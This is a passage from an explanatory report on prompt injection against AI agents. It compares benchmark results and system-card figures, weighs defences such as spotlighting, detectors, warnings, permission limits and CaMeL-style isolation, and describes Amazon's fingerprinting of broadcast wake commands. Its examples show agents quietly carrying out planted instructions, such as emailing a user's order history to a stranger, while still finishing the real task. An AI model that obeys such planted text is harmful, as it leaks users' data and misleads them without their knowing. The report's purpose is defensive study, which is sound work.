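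OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker that searches for effective injections. The models learn to resist these while still finishing legitimate tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model in September, credits this method for large gains, discussed below.

Even after training, the model must judge where each instruction came from, and it can be wrong. In INFUSE, for example, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time. It often mistook planted instructions for steps the task required and carried them out along with the real work, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished would have noticed nothing wrong.

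Ranking instructions also does little against planted text that gives no instruction, such as the buyer's false refund figure in Zhang and colleagues' test.

### Marking outside text as untrusted

The best-known version of this defence is spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024. Software changes the outside text before the model reads it, and the developer's instructions explain what the change means. The software can put markers at the start and end of a passage, insert a special character throughout it, or encode all of it. In the original tests, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%.

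INFUSE tested the simplest form of spotlighting. It put labels around each result to show what kind of source it came from, such as a file, and reminded the model not to treat instructions inside the labels as commands. Attack success fell for all five models, but about one attack in four still worked. The labels also lowered some agents' task completion rates, by 18.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and by 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. INFUSE didn't test the forms of spotlighting that change the whole passage, which might have done better.

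A marker helps only if it affects how the model processes the text, and changing the tags had little effect on the small model that Ye and colleagues studied. A marker also shows only where text came from, which doesn't determine whether an agent should follow it, because agents sometimes have to follow outside instructions, such as those for installing software.

Rewriting is meant to remove the commanding tone from outside text. In INFUSE, the agent's own model restated each passage as neutral facts, then worked from the restated version. This was unreliable, and attack success rose by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The increase may be because the model has to read the injection to rewrite it, or because a calm statement that something needs doing is as convincing as an order.

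### Separate detectors

A detector is a second model that reads outside text before the agent does. If it classifies a passage as an attack, the software replaces the passage with a short notice. The injection never reaches the agent, so in principle it doesn't matter how easily the agent is fooled.

Many detectors are based on tools for moderating chatbots. Meta's original Llama Guard, from 2023, sorted users' messages and chatbots' replies into categories of harmful content. Nguyen and colleagues prompted a later version of it, and a similar model from the Qwen family, to judge whether a passage contained an attempt to override the agent's instructions. Attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time with either one.

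A possible reason is that some of the attacks asked for things a programmer might well want, such as turning on debugging output in a settings file. Such an instruction isn't offensive or obviously dangerous, and it is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it. A detector that is given the passage but not the user's request can't easily detect that. These results apply to chat detectors used in this way, and a detector built for agents could do better.

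False alarms are a bigger problem on the open web than in a benchmark, because injections are much rarer there. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed them on about one archived page in 124,000. At that rate, a detector that caught every injection but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages would block about 1,240 harmless pages for each malicious one. To block fewer of them, a developer would have to make the detector less sensitive, and it would then miss more attacks.

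*AgentCanary* includes tests of three security plug-ins that watch an agent while it works and block suspicious actions. On five open models, two of the plug-ins typically raised a combined score for safety, awareness and usefulness by two to eight points out of 100, and the third made almost no difference on average. One plug-in cut the unsafe outcomes of the model GLM-5 from 9.4% to 5.0% in a test of indirect injection, but the share of tasks that GLM-5 completed also fell, from 96.1% to 85.1%. The best defended model scored 64.1, well below the 83.9 of Claude Opus 4.6 with no plug-in. (Those two scores average slightly different sets of tests.)

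A detector that many products share also brings back the problem of correlated failure. If it misses a malicious page once, it will probably miss that page for every customer, even if their agents run on different models.

### Warnings in the developer's instructions

The easiest defence is to warn the model about injected instructions. Yi and colleagues tried this in 2023 with BIPIA, an early benchmark for indirect injection, by adding a reminder not to follow instructions found in outside text.

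The more insistent INFUSE version separates the user's task from everything else, directs the model to follow only that task, and repeats a short reminder after every tool result. The repetition may matter because an agent's context grows with each step, so a single warning at the start gets further away.

This warning was the best of the five defences in the main comparison. It reduced attack success by 68.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and to 1.4% for Qwen3-4B. A developer can add such a warning without retraining the model or accessing its weights.

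The side effects varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate under attack was 42.4 percentage points higher with the warning than without it, perhaps because the reminders kept it on task. The rate rose by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B, possibly because it had started to ignore text it needed. Developers would need to test a warning on their own model and task before relying on it.

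Warnings worked far better against self-spreading messages than against altered recordings, and INFUSE's attacks were more like the messages because they were readable text. The researchers also wrote the attacks in advance, so the 14.3% does not measure how well the warning would work against an attacker who knew about it.

### Better models are not always more resistant

In the full INFUSE test with no defence, a judge model classed an average of 19.6% of runs as successful attacks across the 19 models. Automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as a changed file, gave an average of 15.4%. The judge may have undercounted successful attacks, since it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied, in a sample that over-represented difficult cases.

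Across models, scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test were only weakly related to resistance. GPT-5, with a rate of 26.3%, did worse than both the much smaller GPT-5 Nano (8.4%) and the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%). Larger Llama and Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but the largest Qwen model was the least safe of the three tested.

A weak model may also fail to carry out an attack because it fails at most things. The lowest rate in INFUSE was 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but many of that model's runs stopped early when they reached a spending limit, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the low rate as resistance. Open refusals were rare, at no more than 1% for any model.

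Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested browser agents on copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They placed persuasive text in parts of the pages that other people can edit, such as posts and event details. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that took it to the attacker's site. They tested each model on 630 combinations of task and injection.

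| Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

The average was 25%. GPT-5 was the most capable and most resistant model here, but in INFUSE it was one of the easier models to attack. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate is less impressive because the model could complete only about a fifth of the ordinary tasks.

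One click does no harm in itself, but from then on the attacker controls what the agent reads. The benchmark measures whether an agent makes that first click, and its tests included no added defences. All six models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest agents would behave.

Mentioning the user's task in the injection raised the average success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. These were small tests on two of the most vulnerable tasks. Someone who publishes a page for anyone to read won't know what each user has asked for, but can often guess. For instance, most agents that open a calendar event do so to get its details.

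*AgentCanary* found lower rates for indirect injection. Hidden instructions in webpages, emails and similar material led to an unsafe outcome 9% of the time, averaged over its 12 models. The average rose to 42% when the agent's stored memory already contained malicious rules, and to 62% when the agent used a malicious skill (an add-on that gives an agent new abilities) whose harmful part was hidden in its code. Agents may follow instructions from their own memory and tools more readily than instructions from a webpage, so a broadcast injection that gets into an agent's memory could be more dangerous later than when the agent first read it.

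The 9% average also covers a wide range. When the injection was embedded in otherwise normal content, Claude Opus 4.6 had unsafe outcomes in at most 0.6% of cases. Under the same conditions, the rate for Qwen3.5-397B was 0.6% with one standard wording and 24.9% with another. Testing only the first wording would have made the two models look equally safe.

The three benchmarks should not be ranked by their averages, because they tested different models and counted different things as success: a click in TRAP, any influence on the agent's actions or decisions in INFUSE, and actual harm in AgentCanary. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), no more than expected by chance. Some disagreement is natural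 because only some of those benchmarks concerned injection, but a good score on one test is still weak evidence that a model is safe in general.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Most of the results above come from attacks that researchers wrote in advance, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that such adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they examined, including several whose original results were excellent.

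*AgentCanary* shows how much adapting an attack to the agent can matter, although this result is for malicious requests typed by a user, not injections in outside material. When an attacking model revised its requests in response to the agent's behaviour, scores fell for 10 of the 12 models. The unsafe rate rose from 21.7% to 39.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 23.9% to 50.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both Claude models became safer, possibly because the revised requests looked more suspicious.

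Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
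| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Indirect injections from an automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |

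Against Opus 4.6, the attacker's success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 79% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached 79% by the eighth. Some situations must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and in about a fifth of them the attacker never succeeded.

Resistance to injection also depends on the setting. The same model that gave way most of the time when operating a computer never did so in the restricted coding tasks. An agent that works through a screen is exposed to whatever appears there, while the restricted coding agent sees a narrower range of material. Quoting only the coding result would give users of a browser agent false confidence.

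If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, 200 attempts would produce an average of 0.8 successes per scenario, and a patient attacker would often get through. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, the model is much safer. Either way, the figure is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's on the same measure. The tests were probably different when Opus 4.6 scored zero in February, so that score doesn't mean later models got worse.

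Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them. But Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests.

OpenAI's improvement is larger. On its indirect-injection test, the model resisted in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%, so failures became 18 times rarer. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. The model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override the developer's instructions. The remaining weakness is thus mostly to injections in outside content, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had noted for an earlier model.

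The OpenAI figure is an average over single queries. For jailbreaks, the same card uses a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a 0.21% failure rate would give an attacker a 34% chance of at least one success in 200 tries. The real chance could be well below that, as the Opus 4.6 results suggest. The attacker in OpenAI's test also belongs to the same family of tools that the company uses in training, and a model may do better against familiar kinds of attacker.

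Both companies have since released newer models. Google's appear in the independent benchmarks, with mixed results. In INFUSE, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest attack success rate of all 19 models, at 41.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 23.2%. These are small, fast models, and Google's strongest models might do much better.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The failure rate has since fallen by a factor of 18, from one attack in 27 to one in 476, but nobody has shown that training can bring it to zero for every possible text. The drop still matters a great deal for an agent used by one person, because it makes many attacks on individuals not worth the effort.

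### One artifact and many copies of a model

A low average rate is less reassuring for a broadcast because it doesn't show whether the failures are spread evenly over many injections or concentrated in a few. OpenAI's 0.21% could mean that every injection has the same small chance of fooling each copy of the model, or that one injection in 476 fools every copy and the rest fool none. The second case is far riskier by the variance formula, even though a system card would show the same number for both.

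In the second case, an attacker who privately tested 500 drafts on a commercial agent would have a 65% chance of finding at least one that fooled every copy. The failed drafts never reach the public, so they give users and site owners no warning.

Real models probably fall between these two extremes. In TRAP, the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. Injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 80 of the 630 combinations and against Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 128. If the two models had failed independently, they would have shared about 16 failures. They shared 72, which is 53% of the combinations on which at least one of them failed. So for text on a webpage, models from rival companies can share many of the same weaknesses.

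Part of this overlap arose because some tasks and pages were easier to attack whatever the model. But with a published artifact, the attacker wants a page that is easy to attack. The overlap was also lopsided. Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable model, worked on the others only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an injection against the strongest model and expect it to work on weaker ones. If most agents ran on strong models, that first step would be harder, but an attacker who managed it could reach nearly all of them.

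*INFUSE*, however, offers some evidence that copies of one model in different products won't necessarily fail together. It repeated 456 successful attacks with the same model and task but in different agent software (Claude Code or Codex CLI), and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the drop may have nothing to do with the software, because an attack that worked once by luck might also fail on a second try in the original program. *AgentCanary* found a similar effect, with one model's overall score varying by 15 points depending on the agent software.

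To estimate the danger from a broadcast, a developer would need to replay each of the few injections that succeeded on many fresh copies of the agent, with different users' requests. A rate of 0.21% would be nearly as reassuring as it looks if most of those injections failed when replayed, but if a few worked almost every time, they would matter far more than the average.

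## Defences that limit what a misled agent can do

Training, detectors and warnings make a model less likely to follow an injection, but some injections will still work. Other defences are designed to limit the harm a misled agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for this approach from the history of computer security, in which engineers learned to protect systems built from unreliable parts.

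The four main measures are giving the agent few permissions, asking the user to confirm serious actions, keeping the part of the agent that reads outside text apart from the part that acts, and tracking where each piece of data came from. Permission limits and confirmations are common in products. Separation and tracking can give much stronger guarantees, but they often stop an agent from finishing ordinary tasks.

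### Fewer permissions

An agent that can't send email can't leak anything by email, whatever instructions it reads on a webpage. This restriction applies the security principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task needs.

Chrome applies the idea to websites. In the design Parker describes, a gating function that never receives page content decides which sites are relevant to a task. It keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. An agent shopping for a T-shirt therefore shouldn't be able to do anything in the user's bank account, even if the user is logged in. The first release tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private data out. The model has no direct access to saved passwords.

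A coding agent can run in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends blocking all file and network access that no rule explicitly allows, as one layer of a five-layer design. The paper found no deployed system with all five layers.

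Permission limits work badly when the attack needs the same permission as the task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its limits on AgentDojo by assuming that the model was already compromised and inserting the malicious tool call directly. In 14 of the cases it analysed (78%), the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. An agent that pays bills must be able to make payments, so a rule about payments in general can't distinguish a payment to the electricity company from a payment to a thief.

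### Asking the user

An agent can ask for approval before it acts, which gives the user a chance to notice that a payment is going to the wrong place. Chrome's agent asks before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, and before it signs in with a saved password. According to Parker, it also "will try to" pause before purchases, payments and messages. Berschadski (2026) is firmer about the business version, stating in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome requires explicit approval before any high-stakes action, such as finalising a contract or sending a mass email. Neither document reports how often the agent fails to ask.

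When an agent asks for approval often, users start approving by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

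Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. Still, someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands is a weak safeguard.

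In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts by default with an automated check called auto mode. A classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. In another test, by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the check missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

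Anthropic also commissioned injection tests from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that checking actions helps. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic review was on. These tests did not include the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

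Human review can help expose a broadcast attack even if most users miss it. If 1,000 users saw the same dangerous request and 13.6% refused it, 136 people would know that something was wrong, and any of them could report it. An automated check, by contrast, may misjudge the request for every user.

### CaMeL

The strongest form of separation keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads outside text, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

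1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. Before it has seen any outside text, it writes a short computer program that completes the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the result of each tool call under a name, such as "page_1", and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. When the task requires understanding a text, the program passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a price or a summary.
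4. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values it depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security rules and blocks any call that breaks them.

The resulting guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add steps to the program. This holds even if an injection completely fools the quarantined model.

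The rules in step 5 protect the data that passes through permitted steps. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the usual method, which attaches labels to data. A value made from trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A value made from two private documents may go only to people who can read both:

{Ana, Ben, Cal} ∩ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal}

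One common rule allows an agent to take a serious action only if the decision to take it was based on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read all the data used to write it.

### An agent compares three kettles

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three kettles. The agent can open webpages, look up the user's past orders and send email. The second kettle's page contains an instruction to email the user's address and order history to a stranger.

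An agent with no separation reads the injected instruction in the same context as the user's request. If it follows the instruction, it looks up the orders and sends the email, then opens the third page and finishes the comparison. The user gets a useful table of kettles and may never learn about the email.

With CaMeL, the privileged model writes its program from the request alone. The program opens the three pages, has the quarantined model extract the price, capacity and warranty from each, and puts the results in a table. The quarantined model reads the injected instruction and may try to follow it. But it has no email tool, and the program has no step that looks up orders or sends anything, so the model can at most return a wrong value for a kettle.

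Suppose the user also asks the agent to email the table to a sister and gives her address in the request. The program now includes an email step, but the page can't change the recipient because the address comes from the user. If the program had to take the address from a webpage instead, the plan alone would no longer protect the user. A rule that recipients must come from trusted data would then block the email or make the agent ask for approval.

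### What the guarantee costs

In tests by other researchers, CaMeL blocked every attack on AgentDojo but completed far fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent. Wen and colleagues found that, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.5% to 30.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which still lets the model decide one step at a time, completed 59.

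These reruns look somewhat worse than the developers' own results, which Kolluri and colleagues summarise as a loss of up to 30% for CaMeL and a related system, FIDES. The choice of model may explain part of the difference, because CaMeL requires the model to write a correct program for data it has not seen, and weak models do this badly.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of separation alone, without security rules, on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed too early. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can add a step, whereas CaMeL can do so only if its program already allowed for that result.

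In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its rules roughly halved task completion, to 37.5%. The rules stopped the few attacks that had succeeded without them. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so the fixed plan alone should normally have stopped it.

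Kolluri and colleagues think comparisons like these are unfair to CaMeL, because an undefended agent can finish a benchmark task without interruption, while a real product would often stop it to ask for approval. They therefore counted approvals on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every serious action needed 48 approvals for the tasks it completed. Labelling data and asking only when an action broke a rule cut this to 32 without reducing task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, also uses the rules when it plans. It completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 24.3% for the agent that asked before every serious action.

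Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but the user may be vouching for an injection they haven't noticed. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users would reject malicious actions when asked to approve them, which looks optimistic given Anthropic's experiment.

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly. Garby and colleagues found cases where it failed to track how one value depended on another, and they note that CaMeL has no formal proof of security. They built an alternative whose security properties they proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks while completing about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on. In both failures, the user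 had told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

### AgentSys

AgentSys, the system that Wen and colleagues published in February 2026, trades CaMeL's guarantee for more flexibility. Its main agent still plans one step at a time, but raw outside text never enters that agent's context. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and returns only those fields. AgentSys then discards the worker's context, so an injection in the raw text can't keep influencing later decisions.

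If a worker in AgentSys tries to use a tool that changes something, such as one that sends a message, a separate model first compares the action with the user's request. The checker receives the request and a list of earlier tool calls, but none of the outside text. If it rejects the action, AgentSys removes anything in the outside text that looks like an instruction and lets the worker try again, up to a limit.

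Wen and colleagues tested the full system and partial versions of it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.78% |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.19% |
| AgentSys without isolation | 62.5% | 50.2% | 8.62% |

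Isolating the outside text provides most of the protection. It may also help with ordinary work, since a shorter context contains less that could distract the model. Compared with the undefended agent, the full system used about four times as many tokens, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many.

The defence is weakest at the returned fields, because a field that holds text can still contain an injection. Even so, attack success rates were low for a small model. An automated attacker that revised its injections after each failure raised the overall rate to 2.06%, and the rate on the banking tasks to 6.94%. On a second benchmark, ASB, ordinary attacks succeeded 4.25% of the time.

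### Teams of agents and computer screens

A security guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without security rules. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. An injection in the database couldn't change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

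The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data to each other separately. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. The fix would also help against an injection that spreads from one agent to the next, at least in a company that controls all of its agents.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at each screen before deciding what to do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a program in advance, with branches for the screens the agent might see. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

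The researchers report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, and counted a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt per task, the protected agent completed 28%. A misleading page could also make the agent take the wrong branch, for example by clicking an advert it had mistaken for a routine notice. The extra checks they tried did not reliably prevent this.

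Chrome's design borrows from this research but isolates less of the agent from webpages. The model that plans each action still reads them, which Parker acknowledges leaves it inherently vulnerable. Only the second model, which approves or rejects each action, is kept away from page content. The agent can therefore respond to what is on the page, but its safety depends on the second model's decisions, so it doesn't have CaMeL's guarantee.

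### When the answer is the harm

None of these measures prevents a webpage from containing false information. Suppose the second kettle's page lists a false warranty and claims that the other two kettles are unsafe. With CaMeL, the quarantined model may extract these claims accurately, and the program puts them in the table as planned. The agent then recommends the second kettle without breaking any permission rule, because it has used only the tools it needed and sent nothing to anyone. Asking the user to confirm the payment wouldn't help much either, because the user has read the same false comparison.

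The seller in Wang and colleagues' experiments raised acceptance of its product using only this kind of influence, and a poisoned knowledge base can mislead in the same way. Garby and colleagues call such cases the semantic limit of tracking where data came from. They point to four separately built systems that had trouble with the same few AgentDojo cases. In one of these cases, an agent quotes a planted hotel review, because summarising reviews requires repeating some of their claims.

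Tracking where information comes from helps when one source can settle the question. In Zhang and colleagues' refund dispute, for example, a rule could require the refund amount to come from the order record. Most product comparisons have no such record, and much of the information comes from sellers. An agent could show which claims come only from the seller, but the user would still have to decide whether to believe them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how a defence could check the meaning of free text inside an otherwise valid request.

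This gap matters more when many agents read the same page. In the invented example of a million agents, 100 followed the instruction to pay, but only ten had permission to pay. If the attacker had instead written the page to slant a recommendation, the agents would have needed no special permission, and all 100 could have misled their users.

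## Defences at the source and across many agents

The defences described so far protect one agent at a time. A company that runs many agents can also notice when the same thing happens to unrelated users. If 50 agents open the same page and then try to pay a stranger, the company can detect the pattern and stop the next agent from doing the same, even though no single agent has access to the others' activity.

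Comparing affected agents can also show which page was responsible. One affected agent may have read 40 pages that day, but ten may have only one page in common. Tracing an agent's bad output back to its source, which Franklin and colleagues list among the main difficulties in defending agents, should be much easier with ten cases than with one.

The best-documented defence of this kind is an audio one that Amazon uses to stop broadcasts from setting off Echo speakers, as they did in 2017.

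### How Amazon silences a broadcast

Amazon was working on the problem before the Echo went on sale. *Audible command filtering* (Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe, 2017), a patent Amazon applied for in 2014, describes devices that ignore wake words and commands from adverts and programmes. According to a Bloomberg article quoted in Language Log's *Alexa disguises her name?*, one worry was that a popular sports broadcast could trigger millions of simultaneous requests to Amazon's servers.

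Adverts are the easier case, because Amazon can get the sound in advance. Its marketing rules, *How to Interact with Alexa*, require advertisers to submit any audio that contains a wake word. Amazon asks for the final version of a television advert at least 12 business days before it airs (*Audio Fingerprinting*). It then makes an acoustic fingerprint, a compact summary of the sound that still matches after a television and a noisy room have distorted it. Amazon stores some of these fingerprints on its speakers, so an Echo can ignore the advert without waking. Amazon does not guarantee this for adverts that play through an Alexa device.

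Rosen, Rodehorst and colleagues (2017), in *Methods and devices for ignoring similar audio being received by a system*, another Amazon patent, explain how to make and compare fingerprints. Software cuts the sound into short overlapping frames and measures the energy in 33 frequency bands. It then records a 1 wherever a particular difference in energy is positive and a 0 wherever it isn't. To compare two fingerprints, it calculates

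bit error rate = number of bits that differ ÷ total number of bits

Two fingerprints of 1,000 bits that differ in 100 places have a bit error rate of 10%. If the rate is below a threshold, the system treats the two sounds as the same.

The same patent describes what to do about a broadcast that nobody submitted in advance:

1. An Echo hears the wake word and sends the sound that follows to Amazon's servers, with the time.
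2. The servers start to recognise the speech and make a fingerprint of it in parallel.
3. They compare the fingerprint with those of known broadcasts and of sounds that other devices have sent in the last few seconds.
4. If one matches, they stop processing the request and send the Echo back to waiting for its wake word. They also store the fingerprint, so that later copies match immediately.

This works because two people in different homes almost never produce the same recording within a few seconds of each other. The servers don't need to interpret the command or check whether it is harmful.

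The first devices can still respond because the servers don't yet have other requests to match theirs with. In the system Amazon described in 2019, according to VentureBeat, a request counts as part of a "media event" when it matches requests from at least two other customers. At least three matching requests therefore have to arrive, and an Echo that gets its answer before then behaves normally. The servers also compare each request with only a fraction of the others arriving at about the same time, and noisy recordings take longer to match.

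An attack is easier to stop when it is repeated. For Popular Science's *An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa from waking during Amazon’s Super Bowl*, a reporter replayed a late-night television joke in which the host ordered paper towels, and the reporter's Echo Dot woke briefly and then turned itself off.

In a February 2018 post quoted by Language Log, Amazon said that "as many as 80 to 90 percent" of devices don't respond to a surprise broadcast. Fortune (2018) reported the same figure. Amazon credited fingerprints made during the broadcast, but VentureBeat's account a year later applied the figure to all the fingerprinting methods together, so the share stopped by live fingerprinting alone is uncertain. These accounts also don't give the number of broadcasts or devices behind the figure. If it holds for a broadcast that wakes 100,000 Echos, 10,000 to 20,000 would still respond.

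Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, examined the software on a first-generation Echo. The device stored only 50 fingerprints, and Amazon sent about 40 new ones each week, mostly for its own current adverts. The speaker sometimes reported a match with an advert that wasn't in its database, so the researchers questioned how robust the method was. They did not test the 80–90% figure.

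The live method depends on Amazon receiving audio from many homes, since each Echo picks up sound from only one. Requests to Amazon may go to different servers, so Rosen and colleagues include ways to compare fingerprints across them. The method doesn't protect another company's speaker in the same living room. Apple and Google declined to tell Popular Science how they handle the problem. Live matching can catch an altered advert, because the copies arriving from different homes would match each other even if they didn't match the old fingerprint. A block aimed at one recording can miss such a change, as happened in 2017 when Burger King's altered advert got past one.

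### Why matching is harder for text

A match between two voice commands is suspicious in itself, but a match between two webpages shows only that the page is popular. Thousands of agents may open the same news article because it interests their users.

A company would do better to compare what agents do after reading. If many of them try to email the same unknown address after opening the same page, and few of their users asked for an email, the page is probably the cause. The company still has to judge what each user wanted, since a thousand agents might buy tickets to the same concert for good reasons. But one decision about a page can protect everyone who hasn't yet opened it, so the company can spend longer on that decision than it could on each action, and can have a person review it.

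Google does part of this for text. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a central policy engine for the Gemini features in products such as Gmail and Docs. When Google learns of a new attack, it can block a text pattern or change the rules on links and tools for the whole service, which is faster than retraining a model. This resembles adding a known broadcast to Amazon's database. Google finds these attacks through its own testing, rewards for outside researchers and public reports. Gavish does not describe any automatic matching across users.

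Gavish also gives no figure for attacks stopped. The post reports a 75% boost in generating synthetic attack data, which Google uses to train and test its defences, but this doesn't measure their effectiveness. Amazon's estimate, which applies to sound, is therefore the only figure in these accounts for how well a deployed defence of this kind works.

### Scanning pages and matching signatures

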